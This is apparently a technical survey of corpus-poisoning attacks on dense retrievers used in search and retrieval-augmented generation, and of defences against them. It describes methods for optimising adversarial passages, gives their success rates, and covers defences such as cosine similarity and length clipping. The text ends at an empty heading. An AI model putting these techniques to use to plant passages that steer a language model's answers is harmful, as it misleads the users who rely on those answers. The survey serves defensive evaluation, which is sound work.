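# Hardening dense retrievers against adversarially crafted passages

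## Dense retrieval, corpus poisoning and how both are measured

A dense retriever is a machine-learning model that turns a query and each passage in a collection into vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers. It then returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Search engines use dense retrievers to find text that matches a query in meaning rather than wording, and chatbots use them to look things up before answering. Many of the collections are open, since anyone can edit Wikipedia, post on a forum or put up a web page. Someone can therefore write a passage whose vector is close to a chosen query's and add it to the collection to push it to the top of the results, which researchers call corpus poisoning. Hardening a retriever against this means changing how the system scores or orders passages to keep such text out of the top results without degrading ordinary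 search too much.

### How a dense retriever ranks passages

The usual design is the dual encoder. A query encoder E_q maps a query q to a vector, and a passage encoder E_p maps a passage p to a vector of the same length; some models use one network for both jobs. The vectors go by the name of embeddings. The score of a passage is usually the dot product of the two:

s(q, p) = E_q(q) · E_p(p)

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by both their lengths, so only their directions count. For vectors of length one the two scores are identical, as *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) points out. For other vectors they differ, because a passage can get a higher dot product just by having a longer vector. The retriever sorts the passages by score and returns the k highest-ranked, called the top-k.

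Because the passage encoder never sees the query, an operator can compute every passage vector once, store the vectors in an index, and encode only the query at search time. Vector search libraries can handle billions of vectors. Large systems rarely compare the query with every stored vector and instead use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only the promising parts of the index. *Efficient Neural Ranking using Forward Indexes and Lightweight Encoders* (2023) contrasts this design with the cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and passage together and so cannot compute scores in advance. Encoding passages separately also weakens security, because a passage's vector is fixed before any query arrives and an attacker with a copy of the encoder can compute it as easily as the operator can.

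Developers train the encoders to score matching pairs of texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, higher than mismatched pairs, regardless of whether the passages are true.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the top-k passages go to a language model instead of a reader. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) write the system as two functions in their survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable*. A retriever R picks the k passages from the collection D that score highest for the query q, and a generator F produces the answer y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where P is a fixed instruction. A common choice of k is five for a language model and ten for a page of search results.

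### Two conditions for a successful attack

*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corpus poisoning, which adds text to the collection a model searches without changing the model, from data poisoning, which alters the examples a model trains on. In older work, the attacker edits a document already in the collection. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) defines one such attack, in which the attacker may replace at most δ·M words of an M-word document with synonyms to raise its rank.

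When a language model reads the search results, a successful attack must meet two conditions, according to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The retrieval condition is that the poison passage enters the top-k for the target question. The generation condition is that the passage, once in the model's context, leads the model to the attacker's answer. Their experiments show that passages can meet the first condition but rarely meet the second. They took 100 questions from each of three collections, added five poison passages per question, and gave the language model the top five results. On Natural Questions, a collection of Wikipedia passages, their full attack changed 97% of the answers to the attacker's choice. Poison passages that consisted only of the question took all of the top five places but changed 3% of the answers. Passages optimised by the method of Zhong and colleagues,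 which read as gibberish, took 99% of the places and changed 1% of the answers.

Zou and colleagues also tested plain false text on the right subject, with nothing added to help it rank. On Natural Questions, about half of these passages reached the top five, and 69% of the answers changed. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, nearly all of them reached the top five and every answer changed. A defence that looks for traces of optimisation has nothing to detect in this text.

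A defence that acts during ranking can only break the retrieval condition. It directly affects which passages reach the language model, but any change in the answers also depends on the model.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Attacks differ most in what the attacker knows about the queries. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) distinguished three levels of this knowledge and tested nine popular retrievers at each level, on a collection of 8.8 million passages. Their attack optimiser, which chooses a poison passage's words to raise its similarity to the target queries, had full access to each retriever.

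An attacker who knows the exact query can easily get a passage retrieved. One optimised passage per query ranked first for all 50 test queries on all nine models. Query stuffing, which means copying the expected query into the passage, needs no optimiser. It put the passage in the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the model, while the attacker's message alone never reached the top ten.

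More often, an attacker knows only the topic, such as a certain public figure, and has a sample of the questions users ask about it. Ben-Tov and Sharif consider this the realistic case, because attackers can't control how users phrase their searches. They optimised the passages on half of the queries for each of eight topics and tested them on the other half. With ten added passages, the attack reached the top ten results for more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine retrievers. Query stuffing mostly failed in this setting.

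An attacker who knows almost nothing has only a broad sample of unrelated queries and tries to get passages retrieved for everyone. With this approach, 100 poisoned passages reached the top ten for 5% to 20% of unseen queries on most models. The earlier results of Zhong and colleagues vary even more by model. Their 50 passages aimed at general questions reached the top 20 for 99% of Natural Questions queries on Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled examples, and for 19% on a retriever trained on question-passage pairs from that dataset.

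A white-box attacker has the retriever's weights and a black-box attacker does not, but papers differ on what else a black-box attacker can do. In Zou and colleagues' definition, the attacker cannot query the retriever. Tran and colleagues let the attacker send queries and see the ranked results, and use "grey-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who can obtain embeddings but not weights. White-box access is often a realistic assumption, since many products run retrievers that anyone can download. Attackers without the weights can optimise passages on another model, but these transfer poorly. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% when they moved passages between two closely related models, and zero between model families. Query stuffing, by contrast, needs no knowledge of the model.

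The standard assumption is that the attacker has insert-only access, meaning they can add passages but cannot read or delete the rest of the corpus. The number of added passages is the attacker's budget, and budgets in the literature are small. PoisonedRAG adds five passages per question, Zhong and colleagues add up to 500 in total (under 0.02% of the collection), and Ben-Tov and Sharif add ten to a collection of 8.8 million in their topic experiments.

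It also matters whether an attack is adaptive, meaning that its designer knows which defence it faces. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, follow the convention of cryptography and assume that the attacker knows the defence's algorithm and thresholds.

### The measures, worked through

Four invented queries show what the common measures capture. Each query has exactly one relevant passage, an attacker has added two poison passages for each query, and a language model reads the top five retrieved passages.

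| Query | Ranks of the poison passages | Rank of the relevant passage | Poison hit at 5 | Poison recall at 5 | Recall@5 | nDCG@10 | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.50 | yes |
| B | 1 and 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | no |
| C | 4 and 5 | 7 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.33 | yes |
| D | 12 and 40 | 1 | 0 | 0.0 | 1 | 1.00 | no |
| Average | | | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

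The poison hit rate at k is the share of queries with at least one poison passage in the top k, here three out of four. Poison recall is the share of the attacker's passages for a query that reach the top k, averaged over queries. The hit rate is the stricter test of a defence. If an attacker's five passages for a query fill the top five and a defence removes four of them, poison recall for that query falls from 1.0 to 0.2, but the hit rate does not change, even though the language model now receives four other passages alongside the remaining poison passage.

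Recall@k and nDCG@10 measure ordinary search quality. Recall@k is the share of the relevant passages that appear in the top k results. nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also depends on how high they rank. A relevant passage at rank r earns 1/log₂(r + 1), and nDCG@10 is the sum of these values over the first ten ranks, divided by the highest sum any ordering could reach. With a single relevant passage, the highest sum is 1, so a passage at rank 3 gives an nDCG@10 of 1/log₂ 4 = 0.5.

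In query C, the two poison passages push the relevant passage from fifth place to seventh, so the language model no longer receives it. Removing all the poison from the collection raises average Recall@5 from 0.75 to 1.00 and average nDCG@10 from 0.62 to 0.85. Any harm that a defence does to retrieval must therefore be measured on a clean collection, because on a poisoned one the improvement from countering the poison hides it.

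Answer attack success is the share of queries for which the language model gives the attacker's answer, here one half. Zou and colleagues count a success when the attacker's answer occurs anywhere in the model's reply. When they checked this rule by hand, it gave a success rate of 97% against 98% by human reading for one language model, and 97% against 92% for another. The measure can be above zero even when the attack fails at retrieval. One of their comparison attacks never got a passage into the top five on Natural Questions and still scored 2%. Attack success and accuracy also need not add up to 100%, because the same system answered only 70% of those questions correctly with no attack.

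### One name for several measures

Most papers report an "attack success rate", but the term has no fixed meaning. Zhong and colleagues use it for the poison hit rate, usually at 20, while Zou and colleagues use it for answer attack success. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), who propose two retrieval-stage defences in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, also use it for the poison hit rate. They pair it with a "success rate" that counts queries for which the retriever found at least one relevant document. In *PRADA* (2022), a synonym-swapping attack, "success rate" instead measures the attacker's success in moving a chosen document up the ranking, though not necessarily into the top-k.

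In the PoisonedRAG experiments, gibberish passages filled 99% of the top-five places, so their poison hit rate was at least 0.99, but their answer attack success was 0.01. A paper could report either number as the attack success rate.

Several works avoid the phrase "attack success" for retrieval. Ben-Tov and Sharif call the poison hit rate "appeared@k". *SilentRetrieval* (2026), an attack with fluent poison text, reports retrieval and answer results separately. With three passages added per query, the poison hit rate at 10 was 94.3% and answer attack success was 69.2%.

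Defences that delete suspicious passages rather than reorder them also need a miss rate, the share of poison passages that the filter lets through, and a false-positive rate, the share of clean passages that it deletes. Both depend on the filter's deletion threshold, unlike AUROC, which is the probability that the filter rates a random poison passage as more suspicious than a random clean one. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published defence evaluations and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate for the threshold the defence would actually use, and that only one gave a threshold-free measure such as AUROC.

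Kumar and Sahaym also found that in at least 8 of the 21 evaluations, the poison passages contained the target question word for word, as the released PoisonedRAG code constructs them. They deleted only that copied question from the original passages, an easy change for an attacker to make. The retriever still returned 93% of the passages for their target questions, but the share of poison missed by RAGuard, a filter that looks at fluency and similarity to the query, rose from 19% to 76%. RAGuard's code was not public, so they used their own re-implementation. The exact figures may not carry over to the original, but the increase itself is hard to dismiss.

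### Test collections and why their size matters

Three benchmarks recur in the experiments. MS MARCO contains 8.8 million web passages collected through Microsoft's Bing search engine and about half a million real search queries. Natural Questions combines questions people typed into Google with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. BEIR includes both, along with collections from other fields such as finance, science and fact-checking, to test how well a retriever handles material it was not trained on.

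Some tests use only part of a collection. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) defends a retriever by rescoring passages under small random perturbations. Its evaluation used 100 queries, with 50 clean passages for each and all the poisoned passages in the pool. Small pools make it practical to test defences that need a lot of computation, but the results do not translate directly to a full collection.

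Whether a defence appears to work can depend on which clean passages the poison is ranked against. Suppose a defence lowers a poison passage's score until one clean passage in 10,000 outranks it. Among 50 clean passages drawn at random, the expected number above the poison is 0.005, so the poison almost certainly stays in first place and the defence looks useless. Among the 2.7 million passages of Natural Questions, the expected number is about 270, which puts the poison far outside the top ten. If the 50 are instead the retriever's own best matches, the pool resembles a real shortlist, but adding every poison passage to it assumes that each would have made the shortlist.

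For search quality, testing on a small pool of passages favours the defence. A random ranking of 50 passages puts the relevant one in the top ten a fifth of the time, while a random ranking of 2.7 million practically never does. A scoring rule that blurs fine distinctions between passages can therefore seem almost harmless on the small pool and ruin search on the large one.

A larger collection does not always make the attack harder, since a passage that outscores all the others is retrieved however many there are. *SilentRetrieval* reports a reduced poison hit rate at 10, of 79.3%, on a collection of five million passages. But when Zhong and colleagues inserted 50 passages optimised against Contriever on Natural Questions into other collections, the hit rate at 20 was 69.6% on ArguAna, with 8,600 passages, and 95.3% on MS MARCO, with 8.8 million. These two collections also differ in the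 kind of query they contain, so the gap may not be due to size alone.

Full-scale tests also include errors from the index itself. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences, used all 2,681,468 Natural Questions passages with approximate search over an index divided into 6,550 clusters. Searching one cluster per query recovered 72% of the true five nearest passages, and searching 16 recovered 98%. The study also calls this figure Recall@5, though it measures agreement with exact search, not relevance. A deployed system's index can miss poison passages as well as genuine ones, and an exhaustive comparison over 50 candidates excludes both kinds of miss.

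## How an optimised passage reaches the top of the ranking

To enter the top-k for a query, a poison passage must outscore the clean passage at rank k. An attacker with a sample of target queries would ideally find the text that does this for as many of them as possible, but searching for that text directly is hard. The score threshold differs between queries and depends on a collection the attacker cannot read. The number of queries for which the passage enters the top-k also changes in jumps, so most small edits leave it unchanged. Attackers therefore maximise the average similarity between the passage and the sample queries, which changes more smoothly.

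### Aiming at the average query

Write Q for the sample of queries and a for the poison passage. With the sums running over every q in Q, the average similarity is

(1/|Q|) Σ E_q(q) · E_p(a) = q̄ · E_p(a), where q̄ = (1/|Q|) Σ E_q(q)

Because the dot product is linear, a passage's average score across thousands of queries equals its score against q̄, the average (or centroid) of the query vectors. If the retriever uses cosine similarity, the best possible passage vector points in the same direction as the centroid.

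Zhong and colleagues maximised the left-hand side over batches of queries. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, used the centroid of each batch instead. This change and better batching cut the time to produce one passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware. Hit rates fell slightly on two of the five retrievers they compared and rose on the other three.

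A two-dimensional example with three unit-length query vectors, q1 = (1, 0), q2 = (0.6, 0.8) and q3 = (−1, 0), shows how the objective behaves. Each query has one genuine passage, which scores 0.8 for that query and zero or less for the other two, so a poison passage ranks first for a query if it scores above 0.8.

| Direction of the poison vector | Score for q1 | Score for q2 | Score for q3 | Average score | First places |
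|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid of q1 and q2: (0.89, 0.45) | 0.89 | 0.89 | −0.89 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Centroid of all three: (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.60 | 0.33 | 1 |
| q3 alone: (−1, 0) | −1.00 | −0.60 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1 |

The average of q1 and q2 is (0.8, 0.4), which becomes (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to length one. A passage at that point outranks the genuine passages for both queries, though it matches neither perfectly. If q3 is added to the targets, the average moves to a point where only q2 is close enough for the passage to rank first. An attacker who can add two passages can rank first for all three queries by using one passage for q1 and q2 and another for q3.

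The table also shows a flaw in the objective. The centroid of all three queries has the highest average score, but it wins fewer queries than the centroid of q1 and q2. On real queries, the average score and the number of queries won mostly rise and fall together. When Ben-Tov and Sharif optimised single passages for eight topics, the hit rate on unseen queries rose with similarity to the centroid.

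When the attacker can add more passages, the usual approach is to group the sample queries with k-means, a clustering algorithm that repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest group average and recomputes the averages. The attacker makes as many groups as there are passages to add and optimises one passage per group. K-means is a heuristic, and Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best split is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general. In their tests, k-means did better overall than other clustering algorithms and a greedy method that reads the collection to learn the score a passage must beat for each query. The greedy method was slightly ahead on some models when few passages were added.

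### From a target vector to a text

The centroid is trivial to compute, but finding words whose vector lies near it is harder. A retriever reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) calculate in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* that a 30-token passage from a vocabulary of 32,500 can take about 10^135 forms.

An attacker can also search in continuous embedding space. Instead of swapping words, the attacker adjusts the numbers that represent them, much as an attack on an image classifier adjusts pixels, then converts the result back into text. This conversion is difficult because, as Su and colleagues point out, the search may end far from the embedding of any real text. Ben-Tov and Sharif think progress in embedding inversion, which reconstructs a text from its vector, could make attacks more efficient, since their attack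 objective amounts to inverting a single vector. Neither group tested such an attack.

The established optimisers use only real tokens, and use gradients only to decide which token swaps to try. They all derive from HotFlip, a method published in 2018 for fooling text classifiers. The encoder represents each token as a vector, and the gradient of the passage's score with respect to that vector gives the direction in which a small change would raise the score fastest. Multiplying the gradient by the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary estimates the gain from each replacement in a single matrix multiplication. The optimiser then runs the encoder on the most promising replacements to get their true scores, keeps the best one if it improves the score, and repeats.

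The gradient gives only a crude estimate of the gain from swapping a word, because it treats the encoder as linear and a swap is not a small change. When Su and colleagues compared estimated with true gains, the gradient ranked the best replacement first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. Optimisers differ largely in how they handle this error.

HotFlip, as Zhong and colleagues used it in 2023, picks one position in the passage at random at each step and considers replacements only there. If it finds nothing better, it can pick the same position again and waste a step. Approximate greedy gradient descent, the method of Su and colleagues, instead takes a few of the most promising replacements from every position. If none of them helps, it moves on to the next-best group. In a test on Contriever, its shortlist contained the best candidate found by any of the compared methods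 more than 85% of the time, against less than 13% for HotFlip's.

GASLITE, Ben-Tov and Sharif's optimiser, changes three things. It averages the gradient over several slightly altered copies of the passage, which makes the estimate less dependent on one exact wording. It changes several positions for each gradient it computes. It also discards any candidate whose tokens change when it is converted to text and tokenised again, because an attacker adds text to the collection and the retriever may split that text into different tokens from the ones the optimiser chose. In a trial with one topic and one retriever, the full method reached the top ten for 85% of the queries it was optimised on. This fell to 71% without the averaging, 74% without the text check, and 81% with one change per step.

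### Adding a message to the passage

A passage optimised only to match the centroid ranks highly, but it does little to control what the model generates. Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG attack therefore splits the passage into a trigger, which gets it retrieved, and a payload, which leads the model to generate the attacker's chosen answer. The black-box version uses the question itself as the trigger, while the white-box version optimises the trigger with HotFlip. Ben-Tov and Sharif also combine the two parts, placing an optimised trigger after a fixed message.

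A passage is harder to optimise when it must carry a payload, because the fixed words also affect its vector. When Zhong and colleagues fixed a line of misinformation at the start of their passages against Contriever, the poison hit rate at 20 on Natural Questions fell from 84% to 12% with one passage and from 98% to 60% with ten. The loss is smaller with a better optimiser. In a smaller test on the retriever E5, GASLITE's hit rate at 10 was 59% for a trigger alone and 53% with a message in front, a difference much smaller than the variation between topics.

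For a known question, the choice of optimiser hardly matters. Su and colleagues replaced HotFlip with their own method in the white-box version of PoisonedRAG and tested seven language models on two collections. The rate at which the models gave the attacker's answer changed by at most five percentage points, and usually by one or two. With GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the two rates were 97% and 96%. Getting a passage retrieved for one known question is already easy, so a stronger optimiser has little to improve.

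### What undefended retrievers let through

Zhong and colleagues used HotFlip to optimise a single passage that ranked in the top 20 for 84% of unseen Natural Questions queries on Contriever, but for none on DPR, a retriever trained on question-passage pairs. With 500 passages, they reached the top 20 for at least half of the queries on each of the five models they tested.

Li and colleagues reran the published code and mostly confirmed these figures, except on a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO. With one passage, they measured a hit rate of 48% on Natural Questions, while the original paper reported 0.5%. They suspect a typo, but a single misprint would not explain why their rates on this model were higher throughout. With 50 passages on MS MARCO, for example, they measured 95%, compared with 35% in the original. Fine-tuning appears to have protected this model much less than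 the original paper suggested.

Su and colleagues report much higher figures for their own optimiser, but they ranked the poison against only 10,000 randomly sampled passages. In that test, one added passage reached the top 20 for 81% of Natural Questions queries on the retriever ANCE, compared with 66% for HotFlip. Against the full 2.7 million passages, Li and colleagues measured 1% for HotFlip on the same retriever. The two set-ups differ in other details too, but the size of the pool probably accounts for most of the gap. Su and colleagues' comparison between optimisers is still informative, because both were tested on the same pool. Their optimiser did clearly better than HotFlip on ANCE but barely better on DPR, where a single passage stayed below 13% whatever the method.

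Ben-Tov and Sharif's test of GASLITE on the full MS MARCO collection is the most demanding, since every poison passage also had to carry a fixed message. With known queries, the poison ranked first on all nine retrievers, so they differ only in the topic and any-query settings. The table gives the poison hit rate at 10 on queries the optimiser never saw. The topic columns average over eight topics. For the last two columns, the attacker had 25,000 unrelated queries and the test used nearly 7,000 others.

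| Retriever | Similarity function | One topic, 1 passage | One topic, 10 passages | Any query, 100 passages | Any query, 100 ideal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 99.9% | 100.0% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% | 62.0% |
| Arctic | cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% | 81.1% |
| E5 | cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% | 47.1% |
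| ANCE | dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% | 39.0% |
| MPNet, dot-product version | dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% | 18.5% |
| GTR-T5 | cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| MiniLM | cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| MPNet, cosine version | cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

Embeddings of queries on unrelated subjects point in many directions, so one passage can be close to only a few of them. A hundred passages optimised for queries on all subjects rank highly for more than half of those queries only on the two Contriever models. Ben-Tov and Sharif link the differences between models to the similarity function and to how tightly each model packs its embeddings.

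Newer and larger retrievers fare little better. Three further models, two of them built on language models, ranked a poisoned passage in the top ten for every known query. With ten poisoned passages per topic, the hit rates were 20% for Stella, 43% for Qwen3-Embedding and 53% for GTE-ModernBERT. Stella's lower rate may partly reflect an optimiser tuned on much smaller models.

Attackers without a sample of real queries can have a language model write one. In the topic setting, these invented queries sometimes worked about as well as real ones, though the results depended heavily on their quality.

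With about an hour of computing time per passage on one graphics card, GASLITE far outperforms the HotFlip-based method of Zhong and colleagues. In the topic setting with ten passages, GASLITE averaged 61% and the older method 16%. Against unrelated queries, the older method never reached 6% on MS MARCO, even on Contriever. This is far below the 99% hit rate at 20 that Zhong and colleagues reported for Contriever on the same collection with only 50 passages, but the evaluations differed. Ben-Tov and Sharif required a message in each passage, counted only the top ten results and inserted the poison as text, whereas the original evaluation let the attacker control the tokens directly. Testing a defence only against the older method, with the poison inserted as text, can therefore make a vulnerable retriever look safe.

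In one of two smaller trials under conditions closer to a product, Ben-Tov and Sharif took ten passages already optimised against MiniLM to spread a negative opinion of Harry Potter, and planted them in the text of the seven novels. A chat application with default settings then split the books into chunks and answered 20 questions about the character. Poisoned text reached the top three results for 65% of the questions, and 35% of the answers turned negative. The same message without a trigger reached the top three for 5% of the questions and changed no answers. The collection was much smaller than MS MARCO, which helps the attacker, but the attacker did not control where chunking split the poison passages.

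The other trial promoted an invented phone brand among 8.8 million passages, including 200 written to advertise its competitors. Ten copies of a plain advertisement never reached the top ten, but ten optimised versions did so for 76% of unseen shopping queries, about as often as passages mentioning the iPhone.

### How much of the weakness lies in the retriever

A low hit rate can mean that the retriever is robust or that the optimiser is poor. To distinguish these, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated an attack with a perfect optimiser. They computed the centroid of each group of queries and added it directly to the index, without needing a passage that produces that vector. Dot-product scores also depend on vector length, so for dot-product retrievers they set each vector's length to the 99th percentile of genuine passages. The last column of the table shows the results.

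On MiniLM the ideal vectors reach 1.3% of unrelated queries and the real passages 0.9%. Better optimisation would barely help the attacker there, so the robustness comes from the retriever itself, at least for this budget and this way of choosing targets. On Arctic the ideal vectors reach 81.1% and the real passages only 18.6%, so most of its apparent resistance comes from the difficulty of finding the right words. E5 and ANCE also have wide gaps, and a stronger optimiser could raise their hit rates without any change in the retriever. The gap is much smaller when the attacker targets a single topic and adds ten passages, and GASLITE then achieves most of what the ideal vectors do on every model.

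The test gives only an approximate upper bound. The ideal figure can be too high because there may be no text whose vector matches the centroid. It can also be too low because k-means may not find the best groups, and because the vector with the highest average similarity may not win the most queries, as in the example with three queries. On dot-product models, the vectors of real passages can also be longer than the test allows.

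### The traces optimisation can leave

An unusually long vector is the most distinctive sign of an optimised passage, but it occurs only on dot-product retrievers, where a longer vector can raise the score. Zhong and colleagues argue that no single direction can be close to a broad set of queries, so the optimiser gains mainly by lengthening the passage's vector. This happens even when the attack targets one query. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's example for the fine-tuned Contriever, the query scores 2.36 against itself, while the poison passage scores 4.29 against the query. Since a cosine cannot exceed one, the passage's vector must be at least 1.8 times as long as the query's. Among the dot-product models they tested, GASLITE succeeded most often where its vectors were longest.

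Optimised passages depend on a few words because of the way the search works. Each step keeps a token because it raises the score in combination with the others, so removing or altering some tokens should lower an optimised passage's score more than that of ordinary prose, which tends to repeat its subject in several ways. The evidence in these experiments is indirect. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the older method's failures on known queries mainly to tokens changing when the passage becomes text. On E5, its passages reached the top ten for only 35% of the queries they targeted, fewer than simple query stuffing did. PoisonedRAG's stuffed passages depend much less on their trigger, the copied question. Kumar and Sahaym found that most still rank high without it, since the payload is about the right subject.

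The most visible sign of an optimised passage is its improbable text. The optimiser chooses tokens for their effect on the passage's vector, and the basic objective does not reward grammar, so the result reads as a string of loosely related words. Average token probability under GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, separated ten of Zhong and colleagues' passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. However, attacks can work without such improbable text. GASLITE kept most of its hit rate on E5 when Ben-Tov and Sharif added a fluency reward to its objective.

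## Similarity function, vector length and the shape of the embedding space

Changing how a retriever compares vectors is among the cheapest defences, because the operator can do it without retraining the encoder. The dot product is the product of three numbers, the lengths of the two vectors and the cosine of the angle θ between them:

s(q, p) = |E_q(q)| · |E_p(p)| · cos θ

For a given query, the dot product ranks passages by vector length times cosine, because the query's own length is the same for every passage. With a query vector of length 1, a genuine passage vector of length 1.5 at a cosine of 0.8 scores 1.2, while a poison passage vector of length 4 at a cosine of 0.4 scores 1.6 and ranks first. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths, so the genuine passage ranks first, with 0.8 against 0.4. Under the dot product, a long enough vector would outrank every genuine passage for any query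 less than 90 degrees away from it.

Real encoders limit how long a vector can get, and the limit differs between models. When Ben-Tov and Sharif optimised passages for known queries on Contriever, the average score was 3.45, compared with 1.41 for passages that simply contained the query. On ANCE, which also uses the dot product, the scores were much closer, at 719 and 710. ANCE's encoder ends with layer normalisation, which rescales the values within each vector and leaves little room for its length to vary. This probably explains the difference, although Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why the optimiser can make long vectors on some models but not others.

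In the fine-tuned Contriever example from the last section, the poison vector has a length of at least 2.8. The longest vectors for genuine passages on this model have a length of around 2.

### Dot-product and cosine retrievers compared

Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that dot-product models are more vulnerable than cosine models. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the two Contriever models account for most of the gap. With one poison passage per topic, the other two dot-product models had an average hit rate of 27%, compared with 26% for the five cosine models. With ten passages, the averages were 58% and 52%. Arctic and E5, which use cosine, were easier to attack than ANCE and the dot-product version of MPNet.

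The two versions of MPNet come closest to a controlled comparison because they start from the same base model. With ten passages, the hit rate was 56% on the dot-product version and 27% on the cosine version. The two versions also differ in training data and in how they combine word vectors into one passage vector, so the similarity function may not account for the whole difference.

Contriever is the only one of the nine models that its developers did not train on MS MARCO, the source of the test queries, and its nDCG@10 there is 0.21, against 0.37 to 0.42 for the others. Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that retrievers are weaker on queries unlike their training data. Contriever was also the only model on which query stuffing worked against a whole topic. Many poisoning studies, including those by Zhong and colleagues and Zou and colleagues, relied on Contriever, so a defence that worked in them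 may fix a problem that other retrievers hardly have.

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so an attacker can raise a passage's score only by changing the direction of its embedding. This is easy when the query is known. In one of Ben-Tov and Sharif's examples on E5, the poison passage has a cosine of 0.976 with the query, compared with 0.905 for the best genuine passage. The poison passage can score higher because it only has to resemble the query, while a genuine passage answers it in different words.

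ColBERT, which uses a different kind of similarity function, gave mixed results. It keeps one vector per token and scores a passage by summing the best match for each query token. When Zhong and colleagues attacked it on Natural Questions, 50 passages of 50 tokens reached the top 20 for 11.5% of queries. With 250-token passages the rate was 20.1%, similar to the 18.8% they measured on one version of DPR, a single-vector model. Longer passages give the attacker more tokens to match against the query, so the number of tokens in a passage matters more than it does for single-vector models.

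### Length cutoffs

An operator who wants to keep the dot product can limit vector length instead. There are two ways to do this. A filter deletes any passage whose vector is longer than a threshold, while clipping keeps the passage and shortens its vector to a maximum length α:

E_clip(p) = E_p(p) · min(|E_p(p)|, α) / |E_p(p)|

Zhong and colleagues propose clipping vector length, but their paper prints the fraction in the formula upside down, which would make long vectors longer. They tested clipping using Contriever on Natural Questions, with 50 poison passages in the collection. The accuracy column gives the share of questions with a correct passage in the top 20 when there is no attack.

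| Maximum length α | Top-20 accuracy, clean collection | Points of accuracy lost | Poison hit rate at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 56.7% | 0.0 | 99.4% |
| 2.25 | 52.4% | 4.3 | 7.2% |
| 2.00 | 52.6% | 4.1 | 3.2% |
| 1.75 | 53.4% | 3.3 | 0.6% |
| 1.50 | 52.2% | 4.5 | 0.2% |
| Cosine similarity | 49.8% | 6.9 | 0.0% |

Clipping vector length at 1.75 practically eliminated the attack and reduced accuracy by 3.3 points. But Zhong and colleagues optimised the adversarial passages for a retriever without a length limit, and much of the passages' score came from length. An attacker who knows about the limit would optimise the vector's direction instead. Zhong and colleagues did not test such an attack, and they warn that length may be a weaker signal when the attack targets a narrower set of queries.

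Ben-Tov and Sharif tested an adaptive attack against a vector-length filter on the fine-tuned Contriever. They set the threshold at the vector length of the longest genuine passage, so the filter deletes no clean text already in the collection. Without the filter, ten optimised passages per topic reached the top ten for 99.9% of unseen queries. The filter caught these passages. They then added a penalty for vector length to the attack's objective, and the new passages reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries with the filter in place. The attack became much less effective when it had to keep the vector length below about 2, but they expect that further tuning could improve the trade-off between vector length and attack success.

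A drop from 99.9% to 9.6% is still a large improvement for a defence that adds almost no overhead, but it may overstate how much protection the length limit gives. The ideal vectors in Ben-Tov and Sharif's simulated perfect attack were short enough to pass the filter, and a hundred of them still reached the top ten for 62% of unrelated queries on this model. Some positions within the permitted length therefore beat genuine passages for many queries, and the retriever's protection comes from the difficulty of writing text that embeds at those positions.

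The threshold will be too high if poison is already in the collection when the operator measures the longest vector, or if a single genuine passage has an unusually long vector.

### The cost of normalising

Scaling every vector to length one removes the length advantage completely, and an operator can do this to an existing index with one division per vector. However, Contriever, which was trained with the dot product, lost 6.9 points of top-20 accuracy (last row of the table), about an eighth of what it had. The encoder had learned to use length in estimating relevance, and normalising discards that information. Even the loosest limit, 2.25, lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, so most of the loss comes from shortening the longest genuine vectors. Accuracy does not fall steadily as the limit tightens, and differences of a point between the middle rows probably mean little.

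Switching to a model trained with cosine similarity avoids this loss, but the operator has to encode the whole collection again. There is no sign that cosine models search worse. On MS MARCO, Ben-Tov and Sharif list nDCG@10 of 0.418 for both E5 and Arctic, 0.412 for GTR-T5 and 0.397 for the cosine version of MPNet. Among the dot-product models, the fine-tuned Contriever and MPNet both have 0.407, and ANCE has 0.388.

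The choice among cosine models matters more. Moving from E5 to the cosine MPNet lowers nDCG@10 by two points and cuts the hit rate of a ten-passage topic attack from 70% to 27%. Neither model protects against an attacker who knows the exact query.

### Crowded embedding spaces

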